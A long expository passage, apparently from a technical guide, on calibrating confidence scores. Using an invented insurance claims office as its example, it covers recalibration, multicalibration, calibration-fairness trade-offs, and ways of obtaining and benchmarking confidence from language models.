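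Correcting the scores often helped little. On 832 two-outcome problems with classical models and tabular data, the uncorrected scores did better than about half of the competing methods, and the best method did better than only about 60%.

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, reached a similar conclusion after testing 21 types of model. Platt scaling improved the logarithmic score in 49.8% of cases, while beta calibration, a similar method with one more parameter, improved it in 67.1%. Isotonic regression slightly worsened the logarithmic score on average but improved the Brier score. The strongest models seldom benefited from any correction. Part of the harm may come from the smaller training set rather than the correction itself, but the experiment could not separate the two effects.

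In the telephone audit, by contrast, isotonic regression worked best for four of five models. An office therefore has to compare methods on its own data and include the uncorrected scores in the comparison.

Extra parameters make calibration worse mainly when they are fitted without penalties. Matrix scaling, a version of Platt scaling for many outcomes, lets every logit affect every other one, so 100 outcomes require 10,100 parameters. When Guo and colleagues fitted it on 5,000 images, the ECE of their 110-layer network rose from 16.5% to 25.5%. Berta and colleagues found that a version with the same number of parameters, but with penalties suited to the number of cases and outcomes, was the best method for problems with several outcomes.

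### Why recalibration cannot improve ranking

Temperature scaling always uses a strictly increasing function, and so does Platt scaling when $a$ is positive. Recalibration therefore keeps claims in the same order by score, so AUROC doesn't change. A fraud model that can't distinguish a staged burglary from a real one will be no better at it after recalibration, although its scores may better reflect its uncertainty.

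Isotonic regression can erase some of the ranking between cases. In the table, claims with raw scores of 0.3 and 0.7 both get a calibrated score of 0.07, so a handler can no longer tell them apart by score.

The office can judge a correction by whether it lowers the Brier score. A function of the model's score alone cannot add information about the case, so Berta and colleagues conclude that if the Brier score falls after recalibration, the improvement must come from calibration. In other comparisons, a lower Brier score does not always mean better calibration, because the model may be better at separating the outcomes, as the *Probability calibration* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used software library, warns. Berta and colleagues also warn against judging by ECE, because binning methods often lowered ECE while making the Brier score worse.

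For the invented dates from earlier, correcting 0.95 to 0.90 barely lowered the Brier score, and no other function of the system's two scores can lower it more on the same 300 outputs. To reduce it further, the office would need a model that better separates correct dates from wrong ones.

### Are neural networks overconfident?

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks gave well-calibrated probabilities. But in 2017, Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was far more confident than accurate, while a five-layer design from the 1990s was well calibrated on the same photographs. Overconfidence grew with the network's depth and width, although they did not claim to have shown the cause. They suggested that once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, training can still improve its logarithmic score by making it more confident. In one run,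 the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the logarithmic score on them got worse.

That result describes the networks of its time. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) examined 180 image models from 16 families and found that several of the newest families were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on familiar kinds of images, but better calibrated on unfamiliar kinds. Using up to 300 times as much pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration. They suspected that the network's design mattered more.

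Recalibration remains useful for many image networks. In Berta and colleagues' 13 two-outcome image experiments, which included older network designs, the uncorrected scores beat fewer than a fifth of the competing methods. Knowing a network's age or size does not replace measuring its calibration.

### Calibration within groups

A corrected score can still be right overall but wrong for one group, as with the typed and handwritten letters earlier. In the invented office, a fraud score of 0.10 might be right across all claims but too low for landlords.

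The office could fit a separate function for landlords if it had enough labelled claims from them. But a landlord may also be a first-time claimant with flood damage, and separate functions for these three groups could give the same claim three different scores.

Multicalibration requires a single score that is calibrated for all of the chosen groups at once, including overlapping ones. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced the idea. For a collection $C$ of groups and a tolerance $\alpha$, it requires approximately

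$$\bigl|P(\text{fraud} \mid \text{score} = v,\ \text{claim in } S) - v\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every group } S \text{ in } C \text{ and every score } v,$$

with an exception for scores that too few members of a group receive. Their motivating case was a bank that gives every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average probability of repaying a loan. The score is calibrated for the group as a whole, but it hurts the members who would repay. If $C$ includes a subgroup made up of those members, the bank can no longer do this.

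The collection cannot include every possible group because that would require perfect predictions, as Hu also showed by considering finer and finer groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit it to groups that a simple calculation can identify from the data, such as a combination of four attributes. Their algorithm corrects the predictions repeatedly, because a correction for one group can worsen calibration for another.

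*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta uses multicalibration in hundreds of models. Meta's engineers struggled to say which groups mattered, so the method takes a list of features and searches for the groups itself. It trains small decision trees on the features and the current score, corrects the score, and repeats until the score stops improving on a separate set of cases. In live tests on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, it did significantly better on 24. Because the method uses each case's features as well as its score, it also improved how well those models separated the two outcomes, which Platt scaling could not have done.

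Some research suggests that multicalibration methods are not always necessary. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) cites recent experiments in which Platt scaling and temperature scaling performed about as well as more elaborate methods, and *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that ordinary training sometimes leaves little to correct. In an earlier study by Hansen and others, isotonic regression was often competitive. Tax and colleagues dispute that study, and on 11 public datasets their method cut the multicalibration error by 56% on average, against 10% for isotonic regression. An office with few labels can start by checking the calibration of its largest groups, and use multicalibration methods if it finds gaps.

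### Calibration and equal error rates

A score can be perfectly calibrated in every group and still lead to very different error rates between groups. Suppose the invented office receives 1,000 claims from each of two regions and investigates every claim with a score of 0.6. The fraud rates are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claims scored 0.6 (fraudulent) | 400 (240) | 100 (60) |
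| Claims scored 0.1 (fraudulent) | 600 (60) | 900 (90) |
| Share of all claims that are fraudulent | 30% | 15% |
| Honest claims investigated | 160 of 700 (22.9%) | 40 of 850 (4.7%) |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 60 of 300 (20%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |

In both regions, 60% of the claims scored 0.6 are fraudulent, as are 10% of the claims scored 0.1. Yet an honest claimant in the north is almost five times as likely to face an investigation.

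Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this. Let $p$ be the base rate (the share of cases in the group that are fraudulent), PPV the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent, FPR the share of honest cases that the office flags, and FNR the share of fraudulent cases that it misses. Then

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

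If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the flags are never wrong.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that doesn't involve a threshold. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for honest people, and equal average scores across groups for fraudulent people. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and they can nearly hold only if one of those cases is nearly true. In the example, honest claimants' scores average 0.21 in the north and 0.12 in the south.

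Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Defenders replied that the score was calibrated for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so error rates had to differ at any cut-off that gave both groups the same PPV.

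Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal error rates need not be a sign of discrimination. In their example, the forecast for each of ten days is an 80% chance of rain in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The sunny days in the first city had a higher forecast chance of rain than those in the second, but nobody could have identified them in advance. Chouldechova focuses instead on how scores affect people. If a high score brings a penalty, people who did nothing wrong are penalized more in the group with the higher base rate.

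The base rate may itself be wrong. COMPAS data record new arrests rather than new crimes, and an office that has always investigated the north more closely will have found more fraud there. Scores calibrated against such labels reproduce their bias. Even after recalibration, the office has to decide which errors it is willing to impose on whom.

### When these methods work

The fraud model suits recalibration because it has a fixed set of outcomes. Every score refers to the same event, so the office can collect all claims that scored about 0.10 and count the frauds. A free-text summary has no fixed set of outcomes, which is one reason a language model's scores are harder to correct.

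Each case also needs a clear label later. "Fraudulent" must mean the same thing to every investigator, and the label must not depend on the score. If investigators close low-scoring claims as honest without checking them, low scores will appear better calibrated than they are.

The office also needs many similar past cases. To estimate a fraud rate near 10% to within two percentage points, it needs about 860 labelled claims with similar scores, and as many again for each group it wants to check separately. A large insurer can collect that many for burst pipes, but may never do so for drone damage.

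Finally, a calibration function applies only to the model it was fitted for. A raw score of 0.9 from a retrained fraud model may correspond to a different fraud rate, so the office must fit a new function whenever it retrains or replaces the model. New kinds of claims or fraud can also make the old function wrong, even if the model hasn't changed.

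## Where can a language model's confidence score come from?

The fraud model in the invented claims office produces a score with every output. The language model that reads the letters produces only text, so the office has to choose how to get a score from it. Its seven options differ in what they measure and what access they need. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) separates black-box methods, which use only the text a model returns, from white-box methods, which use its token probabilities or internal states.

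### The probability of a wording

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For example, a model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Tokyo" after "The capital of France is", as Katz (2026) explains in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*.

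The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its $n$ tokens:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad p_i = P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

One possible confidence score is the probability that the model generates its exact wording, which can be far from the probability that the content is true. Suppose the model reads a letter and gives "3 March" a probability of 0.45, "March 3" 0.25, "3/3" 0.15 and "13 March" 0.15. The most likely wording has a probability of only 0.45, although the three wordings of the same date add up to 0.85. Katz calls this surface form competition. Length also lowers the probability. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a total probability of 0.36, whether or not it is true.

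Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer would still not give the probability that the answer is true. The first stage of training uses the logarithmic score to grade language models on how well they predict the next token. This is a proper scoring rule, so it pushes the models' probabilities towards the frequencies of words in the training text. If most people who write about a topic repeat the same mistake, a model that predicts their text well will give the mistake a high probability. Later training, for instance on which answers people prefer, changes the probabilities again without tying them to whether the answers are true.

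### Token confidence

Token confidence is the cheapest source, because the model has already computed the probabilities. To stop long answers from scoring low merely because they are long, developers usually normalize for length by taking the geometric mean:

$$\text{token confidence} = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Bigr)^{1/n} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Bigr).$$

Suppose the invented office's model writes a date in four tokens with probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.60 and 0.99. The product is 0.56 and the normalized score is 0.87. If the model puts the date in a full sentence with ten more tokens at 0.99 each, the normalized score rises to 0.95, although the date is no more certain. The office should therefore score only the tokens that make up the answer. It can also record the lowest probability among them, here 0.60, to identify which part of the date is in doubt.

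*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Length-normalized token confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, while the confidence the model stated when prompted had an AUROC of 0.71.

Token confidence is easier to interpret when the model chooses from a fixed list, because each option then has only one wording. The office could give each cause of damage a letter and ask the model for only the letter. Katz does the same with rating scales, ending the prompt just before the rating and reading the probability of every point on the scale instead of letting the model write one. The probabilities tended to be more spread out for ambiguous items.

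Token confidence works less well for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The working often contains the answer before the model gives it, so the answer's tokens can have high probabilities even if earlier parts of the working favoured different answers. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested both kinds of model. For four models that answered multiple-choice questions directly, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. For reasoning models, stated confidence did better than token confidence in four of seven comparisons.

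### Asking whether an answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the problem of wordings by asking a second question. The prompt contains the original question and a proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. The developer ignores what the model writes and reads the probabilities of the two possible replies. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) gives the calculation as

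$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "No" 0.18, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. The remaining 0.10 belongs to other tokens, such as "Perhaps", and is ignored. Asking the question requires one extra request with a one-token reply, although the model has to read the letter again.

A model may also accept any plausible answer. The same 2025 paper tested this by asking Qwen3-8B, a small open model, about its own answer to a trivia question and about alternatives. Only one answer can be right, so the scores should add up to no more than 1. The mean and median totals were higher for questions the model had answered wrongly. In the invented office, a score of 0.80 for "3 March" is weak evidence for that date if the model also gives 0.75 to "8 March". Asking about a few other dates takes more requests but exposes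 the contradiction.

### Which models still return token probabilities

Both methods described so far depend on token probabilities, often called logprobs, which the main providers no longer return for many recent models.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which covers models up to GPT-6.1, developers must remove any request for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, do not, so an office that uses either one cannot get a confidence score from token probabilities.

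Even where the setting exists, the probabilities may be incomplete. The yes-or-no method needs probabilities for at least two candidate tokens, but in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 got only the chosen token's probability and ran into server errors when they asked for two or more candidates. Another user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the probabilities disappeared when the output had to follow a fixed data format, which an office would normally use to extract a date from a letter.

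Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini models on its cloud platform in July 2025, when Dong (2025) wrote in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes how to request the probabilities for up to 20 candidates per token. A user later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to reject such requests. A reply to J_Kvt in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* confirmed that Gemini 3.X models intentionally no longer return the probabilities. J_Kvt still got them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

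Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's models use its Claude models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the settings for token probabilities as "ignored". A program that requests these probabilities gets an answer without them and receives no error message.

An office that bases its confidence scores on token probabilities can therefore lose those scores when it upgrades to a newer model. It can avoid this by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers, where it can read every probability.

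### Stated confidence

A model can also write out its confidence as a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to do this in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian and colleagues (2023) prompted chat models to state their confidence instead. According to Cacioli's summary in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback, but remains overconfident if the prompt simply asks for a number.

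Stated confidence is popular because it takes only a few extra tokens and works with every provider. Its typical failure is that models reuse the same few scores. In Dai and Wang's test, three values made up most of GPT-5.2's replies. Gemma 4 31B was more extreme, giving a confidence of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on one set of questions that Kumaran used. Scores like these cannot rank answers, even after recalibration.

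### How a stated confidence forms inside the model

Several studies from 2026 looked inside language models to find out where their confidence scores come from. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can read the activations of an open-weight model, change them, and see how this affects its output.

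Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model works out its confidence when prompted for it, or forms an assessment while answering and retrieves it later. Their prompt had a line break between the answer and the request for a confidence rating. A model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows. The researchers took the line-break activations from a question with low stated confidence and inserted them at the same position for a question with high stated confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. In another test, they blocked the model's access to the question and answer at the point where it was about to state its confidence. This had no more effect than a control. The model had mostly formed its assessment by the line break, before the request for a confidence rating.

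Six measures based on token probabilities accounted for 10% of the variation in the model's stated confidence, while its activations just after the answer accounted for 38%. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question than token probabilities provide.

Kumaran's later paper makes it doubtful that the extra information is about correctness. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to submit it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC across 46 comparisons. Token confidence showed no such difference on average.

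The difference alone proves little, because it would also appear if stated confidence were a rough estimate of correctness and the model withheld every answer below some confidence threshold. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could predict. In the models that answered directly, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. A stated confidence of 95 is therefore better evidence that the model will stick to its answer than that the answer is right.

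Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, reached a compatible result in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They looked for the direction in the activations that best predicted accuracy and the one that best predicted stated confidence. In the model they analysed most closely, the two were nearly perpendicular, so a change along one would hardly affect the other. When the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the directions pointed partly opposite ways. This is a reason to test whether a separate request for confidence works better, although theirs asked for a rating without showing the model an answer.

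Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced exaggerated confidence scores in two 3-billion-parameter models to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. They took answers that the models had got wrong with high confidence and replaced them with the correct ones. In some cases the stated confidence dropped sharply even though the answer was now right, and they used these cases to find the components. Cutting 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections removed about three quarters of the models' internal preference for high numbers over low ones. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) suggests that, at least in the models and task it studied, stated confidence works as a pass-or-fail check on whether the output looks plausible, not as a measure of the steps that led to it.

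These interventions require access to a model's activations, so researchers have run them on open models with up to 31 billion parameters, but not on the largest commercial models. Kumaran's test of whether models submit their answers doesn't require this access, and it gave similar results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

### Sample agreement

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. To measure sample agreement, the office runs the same prompt several times and uses the share of answers that match the most common one as the confidence score. If eight of ten readings of a letter produce the date 3 March, the score is 0.8.

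This works with any model that returns text, but ten readings cost about ten times as much as one and still give only a rough estimate. If the model would give 3 March in 70% of a very large number of readings, a set of ten will often contain that date anywhere from five to nine times. The office also needs a rule for what counts as a match. Software can convert dates to one format before counting, but descriptions of damage are harder to match because two readings can agree without sharing a word.

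### Semantic entropy

In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar grouped answers by meaning before measuring how much they varied. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The grouping step puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. "The washing machine hose burst" and "a hose on the washing machine split open" therefore go in the same group. "The washing machine hose burst" also entails "there was a leak", but a leak can have other causes, so those two answers go in different groups. A second language model, or a smaller one trained to recognize entailment, makes these judgments. Comparing every pair of ten answers in both directions takes 90 checks. Comparing each new answer with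 only one member of each existing group reduces that number.

The office then computes the entropy of the groups, which measures how evenly the answers are spread across meanings. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, then

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c.$$

Suppose the invented office's model reads one claim letter ten times to find the cause of the damage. Six readings blame the washing machine hose, three blame rain coming through the roof, and one blames a blocked drain. The semantic entropy is

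$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. If all ten readings had the same meaning, the entropy would be 0. If the office skipped the grouping and all ten were worded differently, it would get ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the highest value possible for ten answers, even if every reading blamed the hose.

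Entropy also uses information that sample agreement discards. Agreement in this example is 0.6 whether the other four readings all give the roof as the cause or each give a different cause. The entropy would be 0.67 nats in the first case and 1.23 nats in the second. But entropy is not a probability, so the office would have to recalibrate it before using it as a confidence score.

The calculation above uses counts, so it needs only the model's text output. Another version weights each answer by its token probabilities, so it works only if the provider returns them.

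The second model can group together answers that the office needs to keep separate. A policy might cover a pipe that bursts suddenly but not one that has dripped for months. If the second model treats both as "a leaking pipe", the entropy will be low even though the readings disagree on the point that decides the claim.

More seriously, semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats. Suppose a British claimant gives the date of the damage as 01/05, meaning 1 May, and the model reads it as 5 January all ten times. The readings form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is 0 and sample agreement is 1.0, even though the date is wrong. Taking more readings would not help. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from run to run, not mistakes that a model makes consistently.

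Results from Cacioli suggest how often a model's repeated answers to a question are all right or all wrong. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. It was right all ten times on 963 questions, was wrong all ten times on 729, and gave a mix of right and wrong answers on only 308. The wrong answers to a question may have differed from one another, in which case entropy would have flagged them. But where the model kept repeating one wrong answer, neither sampling method could have detected the error.

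### Probes

A probe is a small classical model that predicts from a language model's activations whether its answer is correct. To train one, a developer runs the language model on questions with known answers, records the activations $h$ at a chosen layer and token, and labels each answer as right or wrong. The simplest probe then fits a weight for each activation:

$$\text{confidence} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

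The probe has the same form as Platt scaling but uses thousands of inputs instead of one score. Miao and Ungar used a similar linear model but trained it to predict how often the language model got a question right in 50 attempts.

Once trained, a probe takes almost no extra computation to run. On Cacioli's trivia questions, six probes had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and token. Token entropy, which measures how spread out the token probabilities are, had an AUROC of 0.70, and stated confidence had 0.55. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and stated confidence ranked a model's forecasts of events about equally well, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. Some of this advantage is expected, because the probe was trained on correctness labels. A fairer comparison would first recalibrate the stated confidence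 on the same labels.

Some researchers, including Miao and Ungar, argue from such results that models contain reliable information about their own errors but don't express it. Kumaran's results for Gemma 4 are less encouraging. A probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later submit its answer, but its AUROC for predicting correctness was only about 0.66, no better than that of stated and token confidence combined. How much a probe can add seems to depend on the model and the questions.

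An office can use probes only if it can read the model's activations, which rules out the commercial models it reaches over the internet. It also needs labelled letters to train the probe, and has to train a new one whenever it changes the language model. A probe trained on typed letters about burst pipes may have learned features that do not carry over to handwritten letters about storms.

### Checking the output separately

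The remaining option is to check the model's output rather than rely on its own uncertainty. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of doing this for companies that extract data from documents.

A confidence score can come from a second language model that judges whether the source document supports the output. This requires one more model run and works for summaries as well as dates. But the second model may make the same error as the first and accept a false statement.

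The other approach is to search the document for the extracted value with ordinary software. An exact match scores highest and a near match scores lower. The score rises if the value is next to an expected label such as "Amount due:". Other rules check whether values are consistent, such as whether the items on an invoice add up to its total. None of this involves a language model, so a date that the model invented will usually fail the check even if the model gave it high confidence.

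Matching has clear limits for letters, however. In the earlier example of the burst pipe, the model entered the date of the letter as the date of loss. That date appears in the letter, so it passes an exact match. If a claimant writes "last Tuesday", the correct date fails the match because it appears nowhere in the text. Labels would help with both problems, but people rarely put them in letters. A false date given by the claimant will also pass the check.

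Răduță and colleagues, who work for FlowX.AI, a company that sells such systems, recommend combining several checks and multiply their failure rates to get a combined rate. If a checking model misses 5% of errors and a text match misses 10%, together they would miss 0.5%. This holds only if the checks fail independently. If the text match misses every error that the checking model misses, the combined rate is still 5%. The paper's insurance example uses illustrative figures, so an office would have to measure how often the checks miss the same errors in its own letters. It would also have to recalibrate the combined score before treating it as a probability.

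### The seven sources compared

| Source | Extra cost per output | Access needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | None | Token probabilities | Depends on wording and length; weak for reasoning models |
| Probability of "true" | One short request | Token probabilities | Plausible wrong answers also score high |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens or one short request | Text only | Few distinct values, mostly high; predicts whether the model sticks to its answer better than whether it is right |
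| Sample agreement | Several more runs | Text only | Repeated errors get full confidence |
| Semantic entropy | Several more runs, plus comparisons of meaning | Text only; token probabilities for the weighted version | Repeated errors get an entropy of zero; grouping can hide differences that matter |
| Probe | Almost none after training | Activations and labelled cases | May not carry over to new kinds of cases; needs retraining for each new model |
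| Separate check | One more model run, or a text search | The output and the source document | A checking model can share the first model's errors; a text match accepts a real value in the wrong role |

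## How far can current models' confidence scores be trusted?

Stated confidence is available from every provider's models, so it is the natural choice for comparing commercial ones. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### ConfidenceBench

The benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The first author wrote them by hand and keeps them private so that they cannot end up in training data. They fall into four categories of 50:

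- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
- Calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel.
- Unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

Each model answered every question three times and gave the probability that its answer was right, from 0 to 100. Someone who guesses at random and reports 25 has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, the baseline. The two best models scored 0.103. The worst scored 0.367, and four others also did worse than the baseline.

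The table shows six of the results. Its fourth column gives the Brier score the model would have got in each case if its confidence had always equalled its overall accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
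| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

A constant confidence score is a fairer comparison than the random guesser, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly worse than the random guesser, but its confidence scores still carried some information. Claude Sonnet 4 would have done better by stating a confidence of 0.578 every time.

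ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. On the Brier score this depends on digits beyond the third decimal place, while the scores of the two leaders varied by about 0.01 between runs. A smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins separates them more clearly, at 0.059 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.115 for Gemini. A comparison within one family makes the same point. Claude Opus 4.5 was almost as accurate as Opus 4.6, at 74.5%, but its ECE was twice as high, at 0.141.

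The errors differed by type of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence close to 25 or above 80, and was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions. The best models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They gave a confidence of 25, the value for a pure guess, although their answers were right much more than a quarter of the time.

How refusals are scored also affects the results. When a model declined to answer, ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted a random answer with a confidence of 25. Flash-Lite could therefore have roughly halved its Brier score by refusing every question. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, mostly on word lookup, where models often declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

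The human baseline was one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's scores were the best calibrated by ECE, but one person's results can't show how well people in general would do.

The tested models are no longer the newest. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, and Anthropic released its latest models in November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). As of early December 2026, no ConfidenceBench scores for these models appear to be public. Their scores are hard to predict from those of older models, since Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models tested, did worse than both models from the previous generation.

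A different set of questions can also change which models score well. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. The events all happened after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated of the five, with an ECE of 0.120, but it came ninth of 15 by Brier score on ConfidenceBench. The models with enhanced reasoning were worse calibrated, and GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.395 at a very high reasoning setting. On ConfidenceBench, however, GPT-5 did better at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one. Only one of the five models forecast the Kalshi events better than someone who always stated the base rate.

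### The same answer with different confidence

Published comparisons differ on whether stated confidence or token confidence is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) showed that the result can depend on how researchers measure token confidence.

The study tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations. For each question, it kept the model's answer, stated confidence and correctness label fixed, changed only the text in front of the answer, and recalculated the probability of the same answer tokens. The table shows the averages for three of these texts.

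| Text before the answer | Average token confidence | AUROC of token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the word "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The question with a request for a short guess and its probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The values in the first row are probably low because a chat model usually answers a bare question with a full sentence. A one-word answer is then an improbable way to begin, even if the model would give the same answer later in the sentence. Instructing the model to be brief removes this problem. Asking for a probability had almost no effect on ranking by itself.

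Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout. It ranked answers better than token confidence did after the bare question, but worse after the full prompt. The AUROC of token confidence changed, so the text must have altered which answers got the higher scores rather than just raising every score.

The prompt's effect on calibration was as large. With the bare question, the expected calibration errors of stated confidence and token confidence differed by 0.304 on average. Switching to the full prompt changed this gap by an average of 0.287, and in 8 of the 20 combinations it reversed which method was better calibrated. Kim and Kang counted only reversals that the 95% confidence intervals supported.

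The direction of the change depended on how hard the questions were. Token confidence was low after the bare question, so it came closest to the model's actual accuracy on questions the model usually got wrong. It was high after the full prompt, so it looked better calibrated on questions the model usually got right. The full prompt gave the better calibrated token confidence in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of the combinations with accuracy of 50% or lower.

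These results help explain the earlier disagreement. Tian and colleagues, whose results favoured stated confidence, had no access to token probabilities and estimated them from how often an answer appeared in ten samples. Ni and colleagues, who found in 2024 that token confidence was better for less common questions, read the token probabilities after a prompt that also asked for the model's certainty. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 comparisons from twelve studies. The probability reportedly came from a prompt that did not ask about confidence in six comparisons and from one that did in five. The prompt was not clearly reported for the other four. The studies also used different models and questions, so the prompt may not explain the whole disagreement.

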